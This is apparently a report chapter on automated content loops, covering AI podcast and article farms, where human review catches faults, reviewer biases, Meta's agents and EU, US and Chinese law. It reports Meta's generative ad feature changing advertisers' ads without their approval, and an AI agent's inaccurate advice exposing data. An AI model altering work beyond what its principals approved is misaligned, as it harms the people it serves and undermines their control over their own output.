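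Another program identified people the public might want to hear about, created biographical episodes about them and updated the episodes when there was news. After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot in 2025, it produced a new episode for an existing series. Employees listened to the Kirk episodes before release because the company reviewed what it called hard politics and hard news. Without this review, the program could come close to a closed loop, though it responded more to events and public interest than to data on the company's own listeners.

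The company designed its titles for the search boxes in podcast apps. In Podcast Business Journal's *Jeanine Wright*, Wright explained that a show about whales was called *Whales*. She said that the company had a new show about Kirk online within an hour of the shooting, and that three of the top five results for his name on Apple and Spotify were its shows. A search box that gives weight to exact titles will favour whoever publishes a title first, which will often be a producer who needs only an hour.

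The company released most episodes without anyone listening to them first. Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows* describes what a reporter heard in 19 episodes totalling 202 minutes, or about 11 minutes each. They included sudden groans, randomly repeated words and a lot of thinly rewritten basic facts. At that length, checking 3,000 episodes a week would take about 530 hours, or 13 people working full time. An episode cost $1 to make, and paying someone $15 an hour to listen to it would cost about $2.70. Reviewing every episode would have nearly quadrupled the cost, and the company instead had several language models check one another for invented facts.

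The company said that an episode needed only about 20 listeners to make a profit. Its figures of 12 million downloads and roughly 175,000 episodes give an average of almost 70 downloads per episode, which is above that threshold. But the $1 cost per episode can't have included most of the payroll, because 3,000 episodes a week at $1 each come to only $3,000, far too little to pay eight people. The average also doesn't show how many episodes had almost no audience.

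By September 2026, only about 300 of Inception Point AI's shows were active, and the company had stopped trying to earn money from them, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026). Indicator had counted 4,749 shows about a year earlier. The company has renamed itself Liquid Studios and now says its business is transforming existing content. Wright said some of the publicity was "a PR strategy to get attention", but told Podnews that the catalogue itself was never a stunt. The retreat suggests the shows didn't earn enough, although the company may have dropped a modestly profitable product for a better one.

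Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) describes a more recent operation, in which an engineer makes more than 2,000 podcasts a day, including sports shows with mispronounced names and factual errors. Since Podnews reported in April that he was cloning popular podcasts, he has been unable to sign up with a hosting company that would earn him advertising money, so he hosts the shows himself and asks for donations. He reported 158,208 downloads in 30 days, or fewer than three for each new episode at 2,000 episodes a day. Cutting off advertising can make such a loop unprofitable, but production is now cheap enough that the loop can continue.

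### Articles written for AI search

When people ask a chatbot which running shoes to buy, the chatbot becomes the distributor, and companies want it to mention them. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, describes a commercial system called Ranqo that automates this work. It has four stages:

1. It puts questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Grok and records whether each answer mentions the customer's brand.
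2. It finds questions where the brand never appears and writes a ranked list of briefs, each with a title, an angle and the questions it should address.
3. One program drafts the article, another rewrites it in a more natural voice, and a further one can score pages and propose edits.
4. After publication, it asks the questions again.

Demand Media's software looked for searches that few pages answered. Ranqo looks for answers that leave out its customer's brand, even if they already serve the reader well, so filling a gap may help the customer without meeting a need readers have. Thousands of brands could each fill their own gap on the same question, which might produce thousands of similar articles.

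Kumar, who works for Ranqo, analysed more than 100,000 answers about over 100 brands from March to May 2026. Household names appeared in 73% of relevant answers when tracking began, and small or niche brands in 11%. A small company might want the service because of this gap, but the figures don't show whether the articles help. Kumar leaves that question to a planned randomised trial.

The trial matters because the system's own measurements could overstate its success. The programs write to the same page-quality criteria that Ranqo uses in its audits, so a new article should score well on an audit whether or not a chatbot cites it. In the email experiments by Lee and colleagues, a predictor that had guided the writing similarly overrated later drafts. Tone is also a poor measure of success over short periods, because whether an answer was positive or negative about a brand changed 6.7 times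 as often as whether it mentioned the brand. Mentions can still rise because a chatbot has changed or a newspaper has reviewed the product. A trial in which the programs wrote articles for a random half of the gaps could separate the articles' effect from these other causes.

### Why executives still decide at streaming companies

Film and television streaming services have far more data on their audiences than any of these operations had, yet executives choose what to make. Ted Sarandos of Netflix told Tim Wu, for *Netflix's Secret Special Algorithm Is a Human* (2015), that the mix was about 70% data and 30% judgment, but judgment had to be on top. In Tryon's account of *House of Cards*, programmers likewise interpreted the data before buying the series.

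In 2013, Amazon put 14 pilot episodes online for free and used the audience's response to help choose which to turn into series. It ordered five. Executives had already chosen which 14 scripts to film, so viewers only influenced which of those became series.

The cost of an item probably explains much of the difference. Weeks of meetings add almost nothing to the cost of a $100 million series such as *House of Cards*, but paying someone to listen to a $1 podcast once cost more than making it. A streaming service also orders too few series to test its predictions well, while a company that makes 3,000 episodes a week gets plenty of results to learn from. Cheaper video generation could change both conditions, since a service that could make a watchable drama for a few thousand dollars would have much less reason to discuss each one.

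### Which loops get reported

Reporters choose cases because something went wrong or looked strange. Suppose 1,000 companies use automated commissioning and 50 of them cause serious harm. If the press covers 60% of the harmful cases and 1% of the others, it will publish about 30 stories of serious harm and 10 of other use. Three-quarters of the stories will describe serious harm, although 95% of the companies caused none. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the press could be missing most of the harmful cases.

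Estimates of how much inappropriate content is in the children's videos can depend heavily on what people count. YouTube told the *New York Times* that it had removed fewer than 0.005% of the videos viewed in its children's app over 30 days as inappropriate, a figure that excludes anything it failed to catch. Papadamou and colleagues (2020), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, simulated a toddler following recommendations on the main site from suitable search results, and estimated a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten steps. A parent would draw very different conclusions from the two figures, but both could be roughly right because the first is a share of videos and the second is a chance per viewing session.

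Even basic measurements of machine-made content are often missing. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, from the Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, was still proposing a research agenda in June 2026 to assess how significant such content is.

Most of the people who know how these loops work have something to sell. The TikTok creators were teaching their method, Humann competes with Rosabella, and Wright was promoting a start-up. Demand Media's figures are more reliable because securities law penalises false statements to investors, which is one reason its case, the oldest, is also the best documented.

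Successes get less attention. Podnews gave two sentences to *The Thieves Guild*, a fantasy drama with AI voices that had reached one million downloads, directly below its item on the engineer's sports podcasts. Podnews credited human oversight and care, so even this success was not an example of a closed loop running harmlessly.

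## Where human review can be placed and what it catches

A company that wants people to supervise a loop must decide which steps they will control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person who approves each decision, one who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and one who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Someone who reviews overall results can cover any number of items but learns late about harm to an individual. In a media loop, people can act at six points.

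| Where a person acts | What review there can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | A target that rewards the wrong thing | False claims in single items |
| Approving the brief | A harmful or pointless subject | Errors that the generator adds, and subjects that the software never proposes |
| Approving the item | A false claim or a broken image | A slow loss of variety, and changes after approval |
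| Checking a sample after release | A common fault, or a shift in the mix of subjects | Most individual faulty items |
| Limiting how fast a new item spreads | A serious fault that early viewers report | Faults that viewers don't recognise |
| Choosing what returns as training data | Items that did well for bad reasons | Harm from items already in the feed |

A decision about the objective applies to every item at once. If a headline style draws more clicks only because it misleads people, the company can stop rewarding it by measuring something other than clicks. Reviewers who approve individual items would have to reject the misleading headlines one at a time while the software kept writing more.

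Approving briefs takes little time per item when each brief leads to many items. If software writes 200 briefs a day and makes 50 items from each, a person who spends two minutes on each brief can check the subjects of all 10,000 items in under seven hours. This check would miss errors introduced after the brief is approved, such as a dangerous dose recommended in a script.

Approving every item takes far more time. At two minutes each, 10,000 items a day take about 333 hours. AdLlama's advertisers and the reviewers in Meta's email tests approved each item, whereas Baidu's advertisers authorise Interactor's texts in advance. Approval covers only the version the reviewer saw. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, describes a Meta ad that people at the online bookseller Bookshop.org had designed. An account update switched on a generative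 feature, which added an illustration that nobody at Bookshop.org had approved.

Reviewers who approve acceptable items one by one can miss a loss of variety that is obvious in the totals. Suppose a site covers ten subjects equally, and a year later one subject makes up 55% of its output and the other nine make up 5% each. One measure of variety, the effective number of subjects, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, and here it falls from 10 to about 3.1. A program can calculate it daily, but a person has to decide how much narrowing is too much. The measure also does not detect narrowing within a subject, such as fifty clips on one subject with the same opening.

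### What a sample of 300 finds

Checking 300 randomly chosen items takes 10 hours. If 1% of all items are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty item is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Reviewing a random sample of 300 items a day measures the fault rate well but removes few faults. The site releases 100 faulty items a day, and the sample contains three of them on average. If the sample contains no faults, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all items are faulty, which could still mean nearly 100 a day. Reviewers can also detect a loss of variety if they record the subject of each item. A subject that grew from 10% to 55% of output would go from about 30 items in the sample to about 165.

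Software can point reviewers to the riskiest items. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. No classifier could remove hate speech on its own without also deleting a lot of harmless material or missing a lot of hate. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best classifiers ranked highest. If a classifier ranked the items in the example equally well, reviewers could find about 50 of the day's 100 faulty items by checking the top 320, which is roughly as much work as checking the random sample.

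A company needs people to check both the items a classifier flags and a sample of those it doesn't, because the flagged items don't show how many faults the classifier misses. *QUEST* (2021) simulates a system at Facebook in which people check some of the posts that classifiers have flagged, depending partly on a post's views and its score. These checks can expose false alarms but not faults in the posts that the classifiers didn't flag.

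### How well reviewers notice faults

The 95% figure depends on reviewers recognising every fault they see. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, suggests they may not. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much less willing to report a target as targets became rarer. They cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%, and professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

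If reviewers miss 30% to 40% of faults, their chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to between 84% and 88%. At the 40% miss rate, they would need to review about 500 items, which would take about 17 hours, to get back to 95%.

The effect of rarity may be smaller than the reported average, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Content review also differs from searching for a weapon because the reviewer often has to decide what counts as a violation. Caruso and colleagues describe categorisation experiments in which rarity had the opposite effect. People who received no feedback widened a category as examples of it became scarce. A reviewer who rarely sees a false health claim might therefore start rejecting claims that are merely enthusiastic.

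A company can find out which way its reviewers err by planting known faults among the items they check, which may also make them more alert. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, improved detection in the ordinary displays. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays, so planted spelling mistakes would probably do little to help reviewers find false medical claims. Adding 30 planted faults to the sample of 300 would raise the faulty share from 1% to 10% and take another hour to check.

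Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before answering and showing them the areas they had not yet looked at. Results from having two people search were mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

Reviewers may also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of digit slips and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the task's rules. A reviewer of machine-written articles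 might likewise catch a misspelt name but approve a health claim that takes expertise to refute.

A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. When participants had to supply the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer. People with less favourable attitudes to AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Everyone saw a suggestion, so it is unclear how many missed errors came from trusting the AI and how many from the difficulty of the task. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how reviewers perform when only one item in a hundred has a fault.

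Other evidence is more encouraging about experts. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts labelled text with the help of ten suggestions. They took a median of 2 seconds when the list included a correct answer and 10 seconds when every suggestion was wrong, as long as people who had no suggestions. They generally intervened where the algorithm had failed, but they also took less initiative. This fits the conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability.

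*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they made their own decision before seeing it. A company could apply this by having ad reviewers list the claims that a product page supports before they read the generated text. Explanations from the software help mainly when checking its answer is easier than doing the task unaided.

Mistaken trust in AI can have serious results outside the laboratory. The Australian Computer Society reports that a Meta employee followed inaccurate advice from an AI agent and exposed company and user data to unauthorised engineers for nearly two hours. Meta said that other checks by the engineer would have prevented the exposure.

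### Newsroom rules

Many newsrooms require a person to approve every item. The Associated Press's revised rules require a journalist to review all AI outputs, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). In earlier standards, AP told editors to review AI-suggested headlines and journalists to edit automated summaries where necessary before customers received them. *The Guardian* allows limited uses of AI with human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission, State of Digital Publishing reports. *The Washington Times* publishes some articles under the byline of its "AI News Desk", and editors and newsroom leaders approve every report, according to its policy as quoted by AllSides.

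Such rules are evidence of what newsrooms intend, but they don't show how many errors editors catch. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* summarises research in which newsroom policies prioritised human supervision and verification but were poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in other companies' tools. An editor who checks articles one by one could easily miss such a bias, since it may affect which facts a tool tends to include without making any single article false.

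Other newsrooms publish some machine-made text before anyone reviews it. A policy template in Poynter's *Our use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2025) allows a newsroom to publish material such as chatbot answers without prior review if safeguards are in place and editors monitor the material regularly. The Swedish site Klackspark, which Östgöta Media launched in 2016, published hundred-word reports of local football matches automatically. According to *Automated Content Production*, software alerted the site's 14 reporters to unusual games. After a girl scored ten goals in one match, a reporter interviewed her, and the article became one of the site's most-read pieces that week. The alerts helped the reporters use their time well, but because they flagged only unusual games, a wrong score in an ordinary match would not have triggered one.

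### Slowing the spread and filtering what returns

Limiting a clip's early showings gives viewers time to report errors before it spreads widely. Suppose one viewer in 2,000 reports a clip with a dangerous error. If the app pauses each clip at 10,000 showings, it should have about five reports by then, and the chance of having none is under 1%. A person can then decide whether to release the clip to a wider audience. Without the pause, a popular clip might reach a million people before anyone looked at the reports.

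The limit does little about false claims that viewers believe, like those in the supplement videos on TikTok Shop. It also applies to each clip separately, so 10,000 new clips a day, each shown 10,000 times, would still add up to 100 million showings of clips that nobody had checked. Some items, such as a report of an earthquake, also lose their value while they wait.

Reviewers can protect the next round of production by filtering the training data. Suppose 1% of a company's items contain exaggerated claims, these items draw 1.5 times as many clicks as the others, and the generator produces each kind of item in proportion to the clicks it drew. The ratio of exaggerated to honest items then grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, and exaggerated items make up 37% of output after ten rounds. If reviewers remove more than a third of the exaggerated items before the data return to training, the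 ratio shrinks, so reviewers who miss 40% of them would still reverse the growth.

But reviewers would have to check all the training data. Removing only the exaggerated items in a 3% random sample would cut the growth factor from 1.5 to about 1.46. A company with limited staff could start with the items that drew the most clicks, since these have the most influence on the next round. Filtering the training data would not protect people who had already seen the exaggerated items, or stop rival producers from copying them.

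### Measures that don't need a person on each item

A company can optimise for more than one thing, as Baidu does by rewarding Interactor for accuracy as well as predicted clicks. The results depend heavily on the weights. If the penalty for an unsupported claim were 0.2 points instead of 2, the claim would increase Interactor's total reward once it raised the predicted click-through rate by more than 4 percentage points, instead of 40. A rule that blocks unsupported claims avoids this trade-off but depends more heavily on the program that detects them.

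To detect slow effects, a company can keep a group of users outside the optimisation for months, for instance by showing them posts in chronological order. Large platforms already have much of the infrastructure for this. Lees and Martin Montull (2025), who work on Meta's ad systems, describe thousands of experiments running at once. The company could ask this group and a group of other users whether their time on the app was well spent. It would need about 9,500 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 58% in the share answering yes.

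A comparison group of viewers would lead the company to understate the loop's effect if the loop has also narrowed what producers make. Both groups choose from the same pool of items, so the comparison group would get narrower content too. The company could reduce this problem by giving the comparison group some items that people or software had commissioned without audience data.

Reserved exposure sets aside some showings for material that the ranker has little data on. If an app has 10 million showings a day and splits 2% of them evenly among 10,000 new items, each item gets 20 showings. At a click-through rate of 10%, an item gets about two clicks, too few to judge it. But if 500 of the items share an unfamiliar style, the style gets 10,000 showings, enough to measure its click-through rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Reserved exposure can therefore correct a ranker's mistake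 about a whole style even when it can't identify the best items.

Automatic stops act when a monitored quantity moves too far. Meta (2026) describes a graded version in a system that classifies data. As problems worsen, the controller first conserves resources and then pauses, and it can return to normal when the system recovers. If a systemic fault repeats, the controller halts and hands over to a person instead of trying again.

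In a media loop, complaints could trigger a stop. Suppose an app receives an average of 100 complaints a day and pauses production when it receives more than 130. If the daily number varies only by chance, false alarms will occur less than once a year. But if the app monitors a hundred such quantities, there will be a false alarm roughly every week, and staff might start ignoring the alarms.

The choice of baseline determines whether a stop can detect gradual change. If complaints grow by 2% a month and the app compares each day with the previous month's average, the stop will almost never trigger, even though complaints rise by 27% in a year. After that year, a stop that used the original average as its baseline would trigger within days.

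### How Meta narrowed an agent's job

Engineers can also reduce the number of decisions that need review by giving software less to decide. *The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026) describes an AI agent that adds new columns of data to Meta's recommendation systems. These data feed the distribution side, though the agent does not make media itself. Each column requires matching changes across three code repositories and up to six stages.

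Meta's engineers first gave a single agent all the rules. "It worked in demos. In production, it started hallucinating," they write. For example, it applied one subsystem's naming conventions to another. Beyond a certain point, adding more background information made its work worse. Another single-agent system succeeded 70% to 80% of the time when an engineer wrote special instructions for each job, but only 10% to 20% of the time without them.

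The engineers replaced the single agent with a 1,300-line router and 14 specialist agents. For each request, the router

1. reads the instructions for the relevant specialist;
2. checks whether the column already exists;
3. asks the user for required details;
4. fills in what it can work out itself;
5. checks for active warnings or required reviewers;
6. passes the job to the specialist;
7. reports success or errors.

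Only the sixth step uses a language model, and each specialist sees only the information for its own field. Rijo reports that about two-thirds of the system's changes go through without significant human edits. The remaining third is a good reason to keep reviewers. The figure doesn't show how many of the unedited changes contained unnoticed errors.

A media company could copy the fifth step by using fixed code, which the generator cannot skip, to send every health item to a qualified reviewer and let football scores through without review. But a feed can become monotonous without producing any error, unlike faulty code, which often fails in ways that engineers can test for.

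Meta gives software more freedom in ad ranking. Its Ranking Engineer Agent, introduced in March (Meta, 2026), proposes changes to ad-ranking models, trains them, fixes failures and tries again. People oversee it at "key strategic decision points". Meta says that in its first production rollout, the agent doubled average model accuracy over the baseline across six models. People reviewing its work at those points could catch a badly chosen goal, but they might miss a harmful side effect of one change unless someone had decided in advance to measure it.

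Agents can also produce more than the staff who fix their mistakes can handle. Tina (2026), in *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工*, summarises a Reuters investigation of Meta's wider use of agents. Changes to internal software rose 220% in a year, major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time employees spent fixing problems rose by up to 70%. If these figures cover the same systems, incidents per change fell by more than half, but the repair work still grew. Meta also laid off about 10% of its employees in May, so the remaining staff would have been busier anyway.

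### The case against more review

At $20 an hour, checking all 10,000 items costs about $6,700 a day, or 67 cents each. Checking the random sample of 300 costs $200. In newsrooms, this checking often falls to editors who already have too much to do, according to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*.

Large platforms have less reason to call review unaffordable. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers checking tweets in order of predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, reviewers would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate speech on average across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Covering all eight languages in the study would have cost 7.9%, a much more significant expense. The researchers assumed a slower review process than platforms probably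 use, so the real cost could be lower.

Review also causes delays, which grow quickly when there are slightly too few reviewers. If staff can check 9,000 of the 10,000 items that arrive each day, the backlog reaches 10,000 after ten days, and a new item waits more than a day. A company can shorten the queue by hiring reviewers, producing fewer items or letting low-risk items skip review.

Reviewers also have biases. Moderators of online communities often disagree, but Koshy and Choi (2024) found in *Venire* that limited resources leave most decisions to one person. If that person dislikes a dialect or a political view, requiring their approval for every item gives the dislike more influence over what gets published. A panel would reduce that influence, but a panel of three triples the review time.

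People can also make a good system worse by overruling it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. Those in the treatment group followed the recommendations less often, and the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, to 78.2%. A company that plants known faults to measure what its reviewers miss should therefore also plant sound items to measure how many they wrongly reject.

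## Law, contracts and platform rules

A closed loop can publish a clip with dangerous advice without anyone choosing the subject, writing the script or deciding who should see it. Several companies could still be held responsible: the one that ran the loop, the one that built the generator, the platform, and perhaps an advertiser that paid for the clip to be shown.

Older media rules assign responsibility by role. A newspaper or broadcaster selects what it publishes and is responsible for it. A host carries what other people supply, and is usually responsible only if it learns of an unlawful item and leaves it up. A company that both generates and ranks clips fits neither role well. Its staff don't select each clip as editors would, but hosts are usually treated leniently because outsiders supply their material, and this company makes its own.

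### EU law on platforms and editors

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act keeps hosts' protection from liability for information that a user provides, as long as the host doesn't know it is illegal or removes it promptly after finding out. Recital 18, part of the Act's preamble, excludes information that comes from the host itself. Meta would therefore probably not be protected for a video it generated on its own initiative and put in someone's feed. It is less clear what happens when a user types a prompt and posts the result, because the user decided to publish the video but Meta's software made nearly everything in it.

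The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks from their service and related systems, including algorithms (Article 34). These include risks to media pluralism, elections, public health and children. The companies must then reduce the risks, for instance by adapting their recommenders (Article 35), and pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37). They must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38). All but the smallest platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms (Article 27).

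Article 34 comes closest of any EU provision to covering the loop. If Meta generates clips for its own feed, the generator is plausibly a related system that Meta would have to assess together with the ranker. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building in Grok, a chatbot that also generates images. At the same time, it extended an existing inquiry into X's recommender to cover a planned switch to a version based on Grok. Sexualised images prompted the case, so the Commission may never examine how the two systems influence each other.

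Loops that run across companies are harder to regulate than loops inside one company. TikTok has to assess its own ranker, but a supplement seller that generates videos and copies the ones that sell has no such duty. TikTok can see the videos the seller uploads but not the briefs used to generate them. The DSA doesn't list homogenisation as a risk, so a regulator would have to show that it harms something on the list, most likely media pluralism.

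The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television, streaming and video platforms, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over both the selection of programmes and their organisation in a schedule or catalogue. A video platform normally organises videos, often by algorithm, without selecting them, so it has lighter duties than a broadcaster. But a platform that uses software to choose which videos to make and in what order to show them arguably controls both. Automation would then make the company more responsible, because there is no independent uploader. A company could reply that one video made for one viewer isn't part of any catalogue. The Commission must evaluate the rules by 19 December 2026, which would be a good opportunity to settle the point.

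The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, gives media companies a reason to keep people overseeing AI-generated content. Under Article 18, a very large platform must usually give a recognised media company advance notice and a chance to reply before suspending its content for breaking the platform's terms. To qualify, the company must declare, among other things, that it doesn't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. This protection doesn't affect how the platform ranks the company's content.

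### Article 50 and the human-review exception

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with production. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers, the companies that use the systems, must tell people about deepfakes and about certain texts on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission. Several of these duties can apply to one system and fall on different companies (DLA Piper, 2026). BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December as the starting date for marking, which is probably the end of a grace period for systems already on the market in August.

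The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An obviously animated clip about cacti would therefore need a machine-readable mark but no visible label, even if it gave wrong advice.

The Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, requires no label for text on matters of public interest if it has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission published guidelines on the article in July. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, they require substantive review, not a cursory check, and the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after sign-off. Routine spelling and grammar corrections are exempt from the rules, according to CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance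 on AI Act transparency requirements*.

The condition about later changes could matter a great deal for a feedback loop. Suppose an editor approves a machine-written article on a drug recall, and a program then rewrites the headline every hour to attract more clicks. If a rewrite changes the meaning, the publisher would have to label the text or have someone review it again. The exception depends on whether someone reviewed the text, not on who chose the subject, so it doesn't restrict a program that commissions only articles about one disease.

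Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, objects that the Act's transparency article targets a single point in a chain that also includes distribution, modification and detection. For example, the AI company Anthropic now adds an invisible watermark to text from its newer models, but a screenshot can break the record of where a text came from. The criticism is fair, but the marks could still help researchers study feedback loops. A platform that read them could count how often it showed marked items, and researchers need such counts to distinguish amplification from supply. The counts would miss items whose marks had been removed.

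The AI Act does not regulate most recommenders. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed classing the recommenders of very large social media platforms as high-risk systems, which would have imposed strict duties on testing and human oversight, but the final Act dropped the proposal. Regulators therefore have to assess the generator mainly under the AI Act and the ranker mainly under a different law.

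### US immunity and a platform's own output

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A platform that generates a clip by itself therefore appears to have no immunity for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same about AI-generated text at oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but the Supreme Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

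When a platform and a user make an item together, many courts ask whether the platform materially contributed to what makes it unlawful. Under this test, a platform whose tool corrects the spelling in a supplement ad should keep its Section 230 immunity, while one whose tool adds "cures arthritis" should lose it. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam ads that used his likeness. A federal judge in California declined to dismiss the case under Section 230 because it was unclear whether Meta's ad tools were neutral or had helped create the ads' content. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide who was right.

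Appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms when they rank users' posts. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after her For You page showed her a video of a choking challenge. The Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking of other people's posts. Under these rulings, a platform could be immune for ranking users' posts in Virginia but not in Pennsylvania, and it would have a weak claim to immunity in either state for posts it generated itself.

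A company that loses immunity is not automatically liable. Many claims require proof of fault, which is difficult when no person made the decision. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because he hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent. A company that knew its feedback loop rewarded false claims and did nothing would have a much weaker defense. That risk may discourage companies from measuring the problem, since the measurements could become evidence against them.

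### China's rules for generation and ranking

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover both automated production (generation and synthesis) and automated distribution (personalised recommendation, ranking and search filtering). Companies must regularly review their algorithms and may not design them to cause addiction. They must let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. Services that can influence public opinion must register details of their algorithms with the government.

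China also assigns responsibility for generated content more directly than the EU or the United States. Its 2023 measures on generative AI hold companies that offer such content to the public responsible as its producers, so a company that generates a clip and recommends it can't claim to be merely a host.

Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 divide the work between generators and platforms. Generators add visible labels to several kinds of content and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms then check each upload:

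- If the metadata identify it as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If the metadata don't, but the uploader declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If neither applies, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the item as suspected.

This avoids presenting a detector's estimate as fact and keeps information about an item's origin attached as the item moves from production to distribution.

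In a campaign that began in November 2024, China's internet regulator told platforms to stop pushing highly similar content to users and to address "information cocoons". This campaign comes closer to regulating homogenisation than any EU or US rule described here. But China's 2022 rules also require human intervention to promote "mainstream values" on home pages and trending lists, so the same powers help the government steer what people see. Outsiders have little data to check whether feeds became more varied.

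### Who pays for an edit that Meta made

Contracts can move the cost of a mistake from one company to another, regardless of who is legally responsible to the public. In October 2026, Meta published new Commercial Terms that it planned to bring in on 30 October. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new section on AI features, based on Adweek's reading of the terms. The section would have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever those features create or change in their ads, even if Meta itself had switched the features on.

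The clause never took effect. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that on 23 October Meta moved the date to 20 November, and then paused the terms indefinitely. Meta's notice, which *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) also quotes, states that "our existing terms remain in effect". The details of the clause rely on Adweek's account, because PPC Land could not open Meta's preview to check the wording and Meta has since taken the preview down.

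Earlier wording quoted by Adweek already made advertisers responsible for AI output, but it was written for advertisers who had chosen to use the tools. The important change was therefore that responsibility no longer depended on that choice. Adweek didn't name the document it quoted, but the wording probably came from Meta's separate Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, which appear on the list of paused updates, since Meta told Adweek that it was folding its existing terms for generative AI ads into its main ad terms.

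Meta added an illustration to a Bookshop.org ad that nobody at the company had approved. "This particular ad was 'enhanced' (or ruined, really) by Meta without our knowledge," Bookshop.org wrote. Exverus, an ad agency, complained of translated copy, extra links and images generated from brands' own photos, and pulled live ads to remove the changes. It said that many of the settings were hard to find.

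Even without the new clause, advertisers carry much of the risk. Rijo notes that Meta caps its liability to an advertiser at $100 or the fees the advertiser paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, and requires advertisers to cover its losses from other people's claims. Suppose a shop spent $5,000 on ads last year, and an AI edit to one of them costs it $50,000 in a lawsuit. Even if Meta accepted the blame, the shop could recover at most $5,000 from it. The shop could have prevented the edit only by finding the setting and turning it off, while Meta could have changed the default for every advertiser at once. Putting the whole cost on the shop gives Meta, which controls the software, less reason to prevent such errors.

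However, Meta's contract with an advertiser doesn't bind the people who saw the ad. A customer or a regulator can still bring a case against Meta if the law allows it. Meta could then try to use the contract to make the advertiser reimburse it, but courts in some countries might find such a term unfair and refuse to enforce it.

Most of the opposition that led to the pause was unrelated to AI edits. News publishers objected to another clause, which would have let Meta collect content from the websites of businesses that use its services. Courts in Norway and Brazil blocked the terms with preliminary injunctions. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by imposing unfair terms. The investigation is at an early stage, and the CMA has not decided whether Meta broke the law.

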